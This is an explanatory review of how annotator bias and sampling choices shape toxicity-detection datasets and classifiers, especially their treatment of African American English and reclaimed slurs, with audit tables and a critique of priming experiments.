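# Biased Annotators and Debiased Models in Toxicity Detection

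## How toxicity labels are made and where bias can enter

Toxicity detection is the automatic flagging of rude, abusive or hateful text. Social media companies and publishers use it to remove posts, warn the people writing them, or sort comments for human moderators. A program called a classifier gives each text a score, and whoever runs it picks the cut-off above which a text counts as toxic. Engineers train the classifier on thousands of texts that people have labelled, and it learns whatever patterns link the texts to the labels instead of following hand-written rules.

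The people who label comments, called annotators, are mostly crowdworkers who do small paid tasks through a website. The definitions of toxicity they work from are loose. Perspective API is a scoring service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company. Its page *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. The definition doesn't specify who that someone is. A remark that drives one reader away can be small talk to another, and much of the trouble with toxicity labels comes from this difference between readers.

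### One tweet from search to classifier

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) uses "I saw his ass yesterday" as an example of African American English (AAE). In AAE, the sentence means "I saw him yesterday" and insults nobody.

Abusive tweets are rare. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) put them at between 0.1% and 3% of all tweets, depending on the kind of abuse. A research team that labelled a random sample would therefore spend nearly all its money on harmless text. Instead, teams search for slurs and swear words, or add the results of such a search to a random sample. A tweet can turn up in these searches because it contains "ass", for example.

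The tweet then goes to between three and five crowdworkers, who in Founta and colleagues' early rounds earned five cents for every ten tweets. They see the text without the author's profile or the surrounding conversation. An annotator who knows the construction reads a remark about having seen a man, while one who doesn't reads a swear word aimed at him. If three of five annotators choose "abusive" and two choose "normal", the team keeps the majority's answer, and the dataset lists the tweet as abusive, just as it would if all five had agreed. Other rules are possible. The survey *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) describes a dataset in which a single annotator's judgment was enough to label something hate speech.

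The last step is training. The classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, and training adjusts it to minimize the sum of −log p(recorded label | text) over the dataset. This formula uses only the recorded label, so if three annotators misread the tweet as toxic, training penalizes a classifier that correctly scores it as harmless.

### Two datasets and their definitions

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from two Twitter collections. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) describe one of them in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They started with Hatebase, an online lexicon of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech. They found 33,458 Twitter users whose tweets contained these terms, downloaded those users' timelines (85.4 million tweets), and drew about 25,000 tweets that contained a lexicon term. Three or more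 workers labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. By majority vote, 5% of the tweets were hate speech, 76% were offensive and just under 17% were neither. All the annotators agreed on "offensive" for only 53% of the tweets. Some of the tweets labeled neither are in the collection only because the lexicon lists words like "charlie" and "bird".

Founta and colleagues wanted a sample closer to ordinary Twitter. They collected 32 million tweets from the public stream over eleven days in spring 2017, kept about 70,000 at random, and added 10,000 that had strongly negative sentiment and at least one word from a list of offensive terms. Five workers judged each tweet. Their paper describes 80,000 tweets, but the file they released is larger. Sap and colleagues count 99,996 tweets in it, of which 27,150 are labeled abusive, 4,965 hateful, 14,030 spam and 53,851 none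 of these. Of the annotators, 48% came from Venezuela and 9.8% from the United States, so probably few of them had much everyday contact with American dialects.

The two teams gave their workers different definitions. Davidson and colleagues defined hate speech as language that expresses "hatred towards a targeted group" or aims to humiliate or insult its members. They told workers that a word, however offensive, did not by itself make a tweet hate speech, but their paper never defines "offensive". Founta and colleagues defined hate speech almost identically, adding individuals as targets and a list of attributes such as race and religion. They defined "offensive" language as rude or vulgar language used "to insult a targeted individual or group", and "abusive" language as "strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language using profanity" that can debase someone "or show intense emotion". In trials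 on 300 tweets, workers could not distinguish offensive, abusive and aggressive language, so the team merged all three as "abusive". According to the dataset comparison *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), experts regard offensive and abusive language as fundamentally different.

People swear from joy and surprise, so an annotator who reads "show intense emotion" literally could mark such a tweet abusive while following the instructions. Later studies then merge the classes; *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), for example, combines abusive and hateful tweets into a single toxic class. A tweet can therefore be labeled "toxic" even though no annotator considered whether it would drive anyone out of a discussion.

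It is therefore useful to distinguish the recorded label, which is the one in the file, from the intended label, which is the one the text should have under the definition that the dataset's makers set out to apply. The two can differ simply because coders were careless. Among the tweets recorded as hate speech, Davidson and colleagues found one complaining that nobody was boycotting the "racist" Redskins. The tweet is a protest against racism, and they suspect that coders skimmed it. They also found hate speech that the coders had missed.

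Slips that fall evenly on everyone's tweets are noise. Label bias is a systematic gap between recorded and intended labels that is larger for one group's text than for another's. Annotators over-flag group A relative to group B, for example, when

P(recorded toxic | intended non-toxic, A) > P(recorded toxic | intended non-toxic, B).

### African American English and reclaimed slurs

Most research on label bias in toxicity data concerns African American English (AAE). *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) describes it as a set of well-studied varieties of US English, common among Black speakers but not limited to them, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) puts the number of speakers at over 30 million. AAE has its own grammar. For example, the "be" in "I be tripping bruh" marks something habitual, and the "done" in "I done laughed so hard" marks something completed. Linguists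 have shown for decades that AAE is rule-bound, as *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) points out, but the belief that it is bad English persists, and annotators who hold that belief bring it to their labeling.

Reclaimed slurs cause a related difficulty. These are words that outsiders have used against a group and that some of its members now use among themselves in friendship or pride, such as "queer" and a form of the n-word. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) argues that telling a harmful use from a harmless one often requires knowing the speaker's social identity. Crowdworkers don't see this information, but researchers who use a language model to label text can include it in the prompt. One prompt in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tells the model to assume that the author belongs to the community that reclaimed the word, and defines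 reclaimed use as an expression of "pride, camaraderie, or in-group identity".

Even members of the same community may disagree about how to label a tweet. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis et al., 2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators to judge tweets containing slurs that their own communities have reclaimed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word (the anti-gay slur) and 0.21 for the b-word. Only 21 people took part, so the exact values are unreliable, but they are low enough to suggest that some tweets have no single intended label.

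### Estimating dialect from words

To compare how annotators treat two dialects, researchers need to know which dialect each tweet is in, but Twitter doesn't record this. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) reported that no dataset had labels for both toxicity and African American English (AAE). Researchers therefore rely on a statistical estimator from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016).

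Blodgett, Green and O'Connor took 59.2 million tweets from 2013 that carried map coordinates. For each tweet they looked up the census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people, and for each user they averaged the local shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents. They then fitted a model with four vocabularies, one for each population. The model treats every word of a tweet as a draw from one of the four, with the user's neighbourhood as the starting guess and the tweet's other words as further evidence. From the fitted model they could compute, for any word, the ratio

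p(word | Black-aligned vocabulary) / p(word | the other vocabularies),

which is about 931 for "iont" (I don't) and 810 for "talmbout" (talking about). Given a new tweet, the model returns the proportion of its language that belongs to each vocabulary. Researchers commonly count a tweet as AAE above 80%. The comparison group is "white-aligned English", a name that avoids crowning any dialect as the standard one.

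The estimator is a weak guide to race. Blodgett and colleagues call their census figures a "rough proxy" and stress that many African Americans do not speak AAE and that some AAE speakers are not African American. When Sap and colleagues compared the estimator's output with the race Twitter users reported in a survey, the correlation was 0.21. Findings about AAE tweets therefore may not apply to Black authors. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls recognising dialect from writing "tricky and contended" and prefers dialect labels that come from people.

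The model also ties AAE to respelled swear words such as "axx" and "bxtch", which is a bigger problem for studying toxicity than for most other uses of the model. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found one form of the n-word in about 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. So estimated dialect would correlate somewhat with toxicity labels even if annotators reacted only to single words and had no attitude to the dialect.

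### False positives, and against which labels

Researchers usually measure the harm to a group by the false positive rate, which is the share of non-toxic texts that the classifier flags as toxic. For example, annotators might label 60 of 100 African American English (AAE) tweets and 20 of 100 white-aligned tweets as toxic. If the classifier flags all of these, plus 4 of the other 40 AAE tweets and 8 of the other 80 white-aligned tweets, both false positive rates are 10%, and it appears to treat the two groups equally. But if 30 of the 60 toxic labels on AAE tweets were mistakes and every other label was right, the classifier flagged 34 of 70 non-toxic AAE tweets. The true false positive rate is then about 49% for AAE tweets and still 10% for white-aligned ones.

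| | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic by recorded label | 40 | 80 |
| Of these, flagged | 4 | 8 |
| False positive rate, recorded labels | 10% | 10% |
| Non-toxic by intended label | 70 | 80 |
| Of these, flagged | 34 | 8 |
| False positive rate, intended labels | 49% | 10% |

Both halves of the table use the same classifier and tweets. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, warn that their bias metrics assume reliable test labels, which are not always available. Sometimes there are also very few tweets on which to compute the rate. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, had 502 AAE tweets in their test portion of the Davidson dataset, and annotators had labeled only about a dozen of them non-toxic.

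### Wrong lessons and wrong labels

A classifier can generalise badly even when annotators have labelled every comment correctly. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic Wikipedia comments in its data but only 0.5% of comments overall. The team's early classifiers gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The link between the word and the label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but is not part of what toxicity means.

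A classifier can also learn accurately from labels that are wrong. If annotators keep marking tweets like "I saw his ass yesterday" as abusive, a classifier that flags similar tweets has generalised correctly from its training data.

A person whose post is removed can't tell which of the two faults caused it. A researcher with a test set can detect the first, because "I am a gay man" will have a non-toxic label that contradicts the model's score. The second is hidden because the label is wrong in the same way as the score, so the error counts as a correct prediction. One dataset can easily contain both faults, since a keyword search collects too many abusive uses of a word and annotators then misread some of the harmless uses as toxic. AI alignment researchers similarly distinguish between a system that learns the wrong goal from a correct specification and one whose designers specified the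 objective badly (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization*).

Developers can alter training in several ways so that a classifier relies less on identity terms or dialect. Most of these methods keep the recorded labels. The dispute is over whether they can correct bias in those labels, or whether it is first necessary to change who annotates, what the annotators know about the speaker, and what "toxic" means.

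## Audits of labelled datasets and the classifiers trained on them

In 2019 two research teams checked whether the labels in toxicity datasets vary with dialect. Sap and colleagues used the dialect estimator to give each tweet in the Davidson and Founta datasets an AAE score, then correlated the scores with the tweets' labels. The correlation was 0.42 for "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and 0.35 for "abusive" in the Founta dataset. For "hate speech" in the Davidson dataset it was close to zero (−0.06), which may be because annotators were told not to infer hate speech from offensive words alone. In the Founta dataset, "hateful" had a weak positive correlation with AAE (0.14).

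A single very common word could produce correlations like these, so Sap and colleagues removed every tweet containing a given word, recomputed the correlations, and repeated this for each word in the vocabulary. The correlations barely changed, except for "hateful" in the Founta dataset, where the correlation fell to 0.05 when tweets containing the n-word were removed. Because the check removes one word at a time, a dozen swear words together could still account for most of the effect.

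### From labels to classifiers

Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each dataset. For each label, they computed how often the network gave it to tweets that the annotators had labelled as something else.

| Training data and label | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson, "none" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta, "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

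The "none" rows show tweets wrongly labelled "none", an error that favours the writer and occurs mostly with white-aligned tweets. Overall accuracy hides the problem. On the Davidson data, the network matched the annotators' labels for 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones, because both the network and the annotators labelled nearly every AAE tweet offensive.

The 46.3% is the share of AAE tweets not labelled "offensive" that the network flags as "offensive". These tweets include ones labelled "hate speech" as well as harmless ones. *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* (Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze, 2022) counts 2.8% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson dataset as neutral and 4.0% as hateful. So more than half of the tweets used to calculate the 46.3% are probably labelled "hate speech", and when the network calls one of those "offensive",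 that label is too mild. The figure is also based on very few tweets, probably some dozens in the test data.

Sap and colleagues' other test doesn't have this weakness. They ran both networks on the tweets that Blodgett's team had collected, which had no toxicity labels. The network trained on the Davidson dataset gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for AAE tweets and 18.5% for white-aligned ones. The Founta network gave "abusive" average probabilities of 24.6% and 11.4%, respectively.

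They repeated the test on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, 3,184 of them white and 374 African American. The Davidson network's averages were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users, and the Founta network's were 10.8% and 7.4%. The gap was about 1.5-fold, down from about twofold in the earlier test, as one would expect if many Black users write many of their tweets in something other than AAE. The remaining gap shows that the disparity isn't purely a product of the dialect estimator.

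In their 2019 audit, Davidson and colleagues extended the test to five Twitter datasets: the Davidson and Founta datasets, one by Waseem and Hovy (2016), a partly relabelled version of it by Waseem (2016), and a harassment dataset by Golbeck and colleagues (2017). They trained a simple word-counting classifier (logistic regression) on each dataset, then ran all five classifiers on tweets by users whose language was at least 80% Black-aligned or white-aligned.

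| Training data | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

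"Racism" in the Waseem and Hovy data was the only label that a classifier applied more often to white-aligned tweets than to Black-aligned ones, and it applied that label to at most 0.3% of white-aligned tweets. Waseem had recruited feminist and anti-racist activists as annotators, yet the classifier trained on their labels marked Black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones. This difference may not reflect the activists' judgments. According to Sap and colleagues, two users wrote 70% of the sexist tweets in the original Waseem and Hovy data, so a classifier could easily have learned those two users' habits.

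Another result suggests that biased labels don't fully explain the disparities. The Founta classifier also marked Black-aligned tweets as spam 1.9 times as often as white-aligned ones. But Sap and colleagues found that AAE tweets in the Founta dataset were slightly less likely than others to be labelled "spam" (a correlation of −0.10), so the classifier is unlikely to have learned this association from the annotators' labels. It may do badly on a kind of writing that it seldom saw in training.

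### Three explanations for the same gap

Annotators might treat harmless AAE more harshly than harmless white-aligned English, which is label bias. The dataset's makers might have collected an unusually toxic selection of AAE tweets. Or AAE tweets might more often meet the definition of toxicity that the annotators had to apply. The recorded labels alone can't tell these apart. Leaving aside toxic tweets that annotators miss, the share of a group's tweets with a toxic label is

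t + (1 − t) × f,

where t is the share that is toxic by the intended label and f is the share of the remaining tweets that annotators flag by mistake. Suppose that annotators label 90% of AAE tweets and 70% of white-aligned tweets as toxic. Perhaps they wrongly flag half of the harmless tweets in both dialects, and 80% of the AAE tweets but only 40% of the white-aligned ones really are toxic. Or perhaps 40% are toxic in both dialects, and annotators wrongly flag five in six harmless AAE tweets but only half of the harmless white-aligned ones. Both cases give exactly 90% and 70%.

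Sap and colleagues interpret their results as bias on the assumption that "the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in a particular dialect". They acknowledge this, and add that checking it would take a deep understanding of the norms around profane and toxic speech. The assumption is reasonable for everything that speakers of two dialects post in a year, but much less so for tweets that a research team found by searching for slurs. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot rule out a difference in how much abuse the two sets of tweets contain. Sap and colleagues then ran a randomised experiment on annotators, which avoids the problem because everyone labels the same tweets.

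### How sampling fills a dataset with profane AAE

Halevy and colleagues counted toxic labels by dialect while looking for a way to train fairer classifiers. In the Davidson dataset, 98% of AAE tweets have a toxic label (offensive or hate speech), compared with 80% of other tweets. In the Founta dataset, the figures are 84% and 26%. Maronikolakis and colleagues compared AAE only with tweets that the estimator scores as mostly white-aligned, which widens the gap in the Davidson dataset considerably. They also included HateXplain, a 2021 collection of posts from Twitter and from Gab, a platform known for hosting far-right groups.

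| Dataset | Dialect | Neutral | Offensive or abusive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AAE | 2.8% | 93.2% | 4.0% |
| Davidson | White-aligned | 51.8% | 40.7% | 7.5% |
| Founta | AAE | 13.2% | 69.2% | 17.6% |
| Founta | White-aligned | 80.5% | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| HateXplain | AAE | 45.6% | 39.1% | 15.3% |
| HateXplain | White-aligned | 38.3% | 26.7% | 35.0% |

Much of the Davidson figure must come from the keyword search, so it doesn't show that 97% of what AAE speakers write is offensive or hateful. AAE tweets enter the dataset mostly through a few common words such as the n-word and the b-word, and an AAE tweet about the weather that contains no keyword is left out. White-aligned tweets can also enter through words with innocent meanings, such as "yankees", so the neutral half includes tweets about baseball. Even careful, unprejudiced annotators would have produced a large gap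 between the two groups from these tweets.

The Founta dataset looks safer because its makers describe most of it as a random sample, but that description fits only the 80,000 tweets in their paper. According to Halevy and colleagues, 12.6% of those tweets, or about 10,000, were abusive. The file that Founta's team released has 20,000 more tweets and contains 27,150 abusive ones in total. About 17,000 of the added tweets must therefore be labelled abusive, a far higher share than a random sample of Twitter would contain. Both 2019 audits used this larger file.

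The pattern partly reverses in HateXplain, where annotators labelled white-aligned posts hateful more than twice as often as AAE posts, but still labelled AAE posts "offensive" more often. Much of the white-aligned hate presumably comes from Gab. The exact shares are uncertain because there are only 1,103 AAE posts, but the reversal shows how much the results depend on where the posts come from.

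Maronikolakis and colleagues tried to remove the imbalance by training on equal numbers of AAE and white-aligned tweets from the Davidson dataset. Their classifier (a version of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018) still marked about 95% of AAE tweets as offensive, and they suggest that annotator bias may be the reason. The experiment can't show this because the balanced sample kept the original proportions of labels, so about 93% of its AAE tweets were still labelled offensive, whatever the reason for those labels.

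Narrow sampling can lead a classifier to treat words unrelated to abuse as signs of it. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) summarises a 2019 study by Wiegand and colleagues, who found "football" and "commentator" among the words most strongly tied to the hateful class of one dataset and traced this to narrow sampling. Harmless features of African American English (AAE) could become associated with hate in the same way.

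### Swear words, grammar and spelling

To hold the words fixed, Davidson and colleagues repeated their comparison using only tweets that contain the n-word in the spelling common in AAE. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset called 57.8% of the Black-aligned tweets hate speech and 41.8% offensive, compared with 64.5% and 34.7% of the white-aligned tweets. It therefore flags over 99% of both groups, as does the Founta classifier. The harm still falls on Black users, because the n-word is fifteen times as common in Black-aligned tweets. Davidson and colleagues stress that disparities tend to persist in this test, and some do persist in how severe a label the tweets get. For example, among tweets with the b-word, the Founta classifier called 7.4% of the Black-aligned ones hateful and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones.

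Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested which features of AAE lead the classifiers to flag tweets. They trained one BERT model on each of the two datasets and ran both models on 50,000 tweets that the estimator scored as at least 90% AAE. They then took about 6,000 of these tweets that contained swear words and replaced each swear word with a milder one of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass" or "man" for the n-word.

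| Label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, "offensive" | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson, "hate speech" | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta, "abusive" | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta, "hateful" | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Swear words clearly matter, but a large share of the tweets were still flagged without them. Faulty rewording explains some of these flags. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 tweets by hand, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. If the other 22% still counted as offensive at the rate from before the rewording, so would about 55% of the properly reworded tweets, roughly twice the 28.5% for the full set of AAE tweets. People also tend to swear in tweets that are rude in other ways, so some of the remaining flags may be correct.

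Harris and colleagues listed phrases typical of four grammatical features of AAE, among them the habitual "be" and multiple negation. Tweets with these features were classified much like AAE tweets in general, and the Davidson model labelled 25% to 29% of them offensive. The researchers conclude that the four features have little impact, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on swear words. The phrase lists include the n-word and "bitches", the multiple-negation group had only 138 tweets, and every comparison was between AAE tweets and other AAE tweets. If the models penalised AAE grammar in general, they would penalise both groups equally and the test would show no difference.

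Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the swear-word experiment in 2023. The models also flagged reworded tweets less often in their tests, but the size of the drop depended heavily on which replacements they chose. The direction of Harris and colleagues' result is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

Nonstandard spelling can raise a toxicity score even when the text contains no profanity. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) report that the open-source classifier Detoxify scores "I can't forget you" at 0.03 out of 1 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.76. They also counted expressions from a dictionary of African American English (AAE) in tweets, YouTube reviews and transcribed interviews, controlling statistically for grammar, vocabulary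 and meaning. In most settings, text with more AAE expressions still tended to get worse scores from most of the six toxicity and sentiment tools, though the association was weaker in the spoken interviews. The dictionary includes reclaimed slurs, so these results don't isolate the effect of the dialect's harmless expressions.

### When the definition includes swearing

Harris and colleagues interpret "offensive" in the Davidson dataset as covering any text that contains profanity, whether or not it hurts anyone. On that reading, an annotator who marks "I saw his ass yesterday" as offensive has applied the intended label, so there is no label bias to correct. AAE speakers would still have more posts removed, because the rule treats their everyday vocabulary as offensive. Better-trained annotators would apply the rule more consistently and might flag even more AAE.

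One such dispute concerns the n-word. Waseem and co-workers argued in 2018 that the word should never be classed as offensive, because AAE speakers use it so widely. Davidson and colleagues agree that African Americans shouldn't be penalised for using it, but object that the argument leaves open what to do when a white user says it about a Black user, and a classifier given only the text can't distinguish the two cases. The near-zero correlation for "hate speech" suggests that a narrower definition helps, at least in the labels. The benefit does not seem to have carried over to classifiers, since the one trained on the Davidson dataset still labelled Black-aligned tweets as hate speech 2.6 times as often.

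### Audits from 2025 and 2026

The two audits of 2019 remain the standard references, and the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) still relies on them for its argument about dialect. Several recent audits test models instead of datasets, and some still make the old assumption. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) ran 10,000 AAE and 10,000 white-aligned tweets through toxic-bert, a public classifier trained on online comments from Jigsaw. The AAE tweets had an average toxicity score of 0.28 and the white-aligned tweets 0.15, so the pattern also appears in a classifier that wasn't trained on tweets. However, Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless when computing false positive rates, and acknowledges that some may not be.

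Comparing the same message in two dialects would remove the need for any such assumption. In one dataset of paired tweets, crowdworkers rewrote AAE tweets in standard English. But *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) points out that the workers were also instructed to change vocabulary and formality, so a difference in scores could reflect either of those changes rather than dialect.

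Language models used as annotators also tend to rate text in AAE as more toxic. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models did so, though the average difference was small. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found errors in both directions in image generators' safety filters, with one filter over-flagging harmless prompts in AAE and another missing harmful ones.

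For *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected labels from people who speak the dialect, which the toxicity audits could not do. They studied emotion instead of toxicity, in 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets dense in AAE features, they used only the labels of African American annotators fluent in AAE. Among tweets labelled as having no anger, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, predicted anger in 60% of the AAE-dense ones and 25% of the others. Profanity was more closely associated with the models' predictions and the labels of annotators who don't speak AAE than with the labels of those who do.

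This supports the suspicion that outsiders take AAE swearing too literally, but there were only three AAE-speaking annotators, and many tweets had a label from just one of them. These annotators also marked more anger in the AAE-dense tweets than the outsiders did, and more of every other emotion except disgust, so they did not simply find the tweets milder.

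## Experiments that told annotators who was speaking

Sap and colleagues kept the tweets fixed and changed only what annotators knew about them. Their result is still the main causal evidence that toxicity labels depend on who the annotator thinks is speaking.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labeled 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets, with a mix of dialects and toxicity labels, under three conditions. In the control condition, 110 workers saw only the tweet. In the dialect priming condition, 143 workers also saw an AI system's guess at the dialect, such as AAE. In the race priming condition, 81 workers saw the same guess turned into a description of the author, such as "likely Black/African American". Each condition had its own workers and collected five annotations per tweet. Primed workers could tick a box if the guess seemed wrong.

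There were two questions: whether the tweet seemed offensive to the worker, and whether it could be considered offensive to anyone. These are the answers for AAE tweets:

| Question | Condition | No | Maybe | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone | Control | 32.3% | 25.1% | 42.5% |
| Offensive to anyone | Dialect priming | 44.1% | 22.7% | 33.1% |
| Offensive to anyone | Race priming | 41.4% | 28.4% | 30.1% |
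| Offensive to you | Control | 60.6% | 12.5% | 26.9% |
| Offensive to you | Dialect priming | 64.0% | 12.8% | 23.2% |
| Offensive to you | Race priming | 67.0% | 15.0% | 18.0% |

Sap's team scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. On the "anyone" question the average fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either kind of priming. Race priming produced fewer "yes" answers than dialect priming but more "maybe" answers, so the averages were the same. On the "you" question only race priming lowered the average by a statistically significant amount, from 0.33 to 0.25.

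Taken literally, the answer to the "anyone" question shouldn't depend on the speaker, because someone could take offence either way. Workers seem to have read the question more loosely, perhaps as whether offence would be reasonable. Dialect priming changed these answers more than it changed workers' own reactions.

### The speaker an annotator imagines

The usual explanation is that an annotator who sees only the text has to imagine who wrote it. "Wussup" followed by the n-word is a greeting if one Black friend writes it to another, and probably an insult if a white stranger does. *Contextual determinants on the meaning of the N word* argues that a slur is an effect of saying something in a particular setting, so the word alone doesn't determine whether a slur has occurred. It accepts that most people hear the n-word as a slur by default. An annotator who doesn't know the setting will often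 do the same.

Readers can form an impression of the author from text alone. In *Black or White but never neutral* (2021), Black and white participants guessed the race of the authors of 100 texts. More than 70% of both groups guessed that the author was Black for 9 of the texts and white for 23. Because the participants were asked to guess, the result doesn't show that annotators do this unprompted.

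It also raises a difficulty for the explanation. If an annotator can already tell from a tweet's AAE that its author is Black, telling them the tweet is in AAE adds no information. Priming should then help only annotators who miss the dialect, or those who recognise it but don't know what its speakers consider rude. Annotators in the second group need to learn a norm, and they happened to be taught one in the experiment.

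### Other explanations for the drop

Workers in both priming conditions were told that certain words are "usually less toxic when used by a minority", and that the n-word and the suffix "-ass" are harmless in AAE. The race priming instructions also included worked examples. Two had a Black author, one using "ass" and the other the n-word, and the answer key marked both as not toxic. A worker could have lowered their ratings by following these hints without imagining a different speaker.

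The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of telling annotators who the speaker is and telling them the norm. To separate the two effects, researchers would need one group that learns only who the speaker is and another that learns only the norm. If the norm accounts for most of the effect, a dataset's makers could write it into their instructions and avoid guessing anyone's race, which estimated dialect predicts poorly.

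Workers may also have adjusted their answers to look unprejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. About 75% of the workers were white, and someone who reads that the author is probably Black, and that the researchers consider these words harmless, can tell which answer the researchers would prefer. The results fit this explanation fairly well, because naming the author's race changed what workers reported about their own reactions, while naming only the dialect had no significant effect. But a sincere change of mind could produce the same pattern.

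The share of white workers may affect the unprimed ratings less than expected, because *Annotators with Attitudes* found no significant difference between white and Black annotators in how offensive they rated AAE tweets. It is unknown whether Black annotators would respond to priming in the same way.

The study also has some common weaknesses. Sap's team doesn't describe how workers ended up in each condition. If workers picked the task themselves, the groups could have differed before the experiment. The 81 workers in the race priming condition supplied about 6,750 annotations, or 83 each on average, and the paper describes only a t test on the means. If the test treated all these annotations as independent, it made the result look more certain than it is. An effect of 11 points on a 100-point scale would probably remain significant under a stricter test, but the reported p-values deserve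 little weight.

The paper also gives results only for AAE tweets, though the workers rated tweets in other dialects too. The ratings of those other tweets would show whether priming made the workers more lenient towards AAE in particular or towards all tweets.

### A lower rating can be a worse one

Even if priming worked as intended, the drop doesn't show that the new labels are more accurate. Suppose 20% of the AAE tweets are offensive and control workers caught all of them. To reach 42.5% "yes" answers, they must also have flagged 28% of the harmless tweets. With race priming, the rate was 30.1%. Workers could have still caught every offensive tweet and wrongly flagged only 13% of the harmless ones, or they could have flagged as many harmless tweets as before and caught only 38% of the offensive ones.

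The first outcome would greatly reduce label bias, while the second would leave Black users less protected from abuse by other AAE speakers. To tell which occurred, someone would have to compare the primed labels with AAE speakers' own labels. Milder labels aren't necessarily closer to theirs, since AAE speakers marked more anger than outsiders did in the study by Dorn, Chance and colleagues.

### The same words from a member and an outsider

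Other researchers have named the speaker's group directly and asked members of that group to judge. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* used tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles. The researchers chose tweets that used a slur in a possibly harmless way but that the classifier Detoxify scored as highly toxic. They turned these into 109 templates with a gap in place of the slur, and filled the gap with each of several LGBTQ+ slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the resulting texts, two annotators per text. They judged each text twice, first supposing that the author belonged to the group the slur names, and then that the author didn't.

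The annotators labelled 15.5% of the texts harmful when told the author belonged to the group and 82.4% when told the author was an outsider. The gap is far larger than in the priming experiment, but much of it comes from the definition of harm. Their list had eleven ways a post can be harmful, nine of which apply only if the author is an outsider. Under this list, a gay man who uses a slur pejoratively or stereotypes a minority isn't doing harm unless he also threatens someone or defends an oppressive system. The same annotators also judged both versions, so they knew what the researchers were comparing.

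The annotators' judgments also depended on how a post used the slur. They were less likely to label an outsider's post harmful if it quoted a slur, recalled hearing one or objected to someone else's use of one. They were more likely to label a member's post harmful if it applied the slur to other people. They agreed with each other less about outsiders' posts (a kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about members' posts (0.80), even after the researchers had removed 88 cases in which one annotator chose "harmful" and the other "not harmful".

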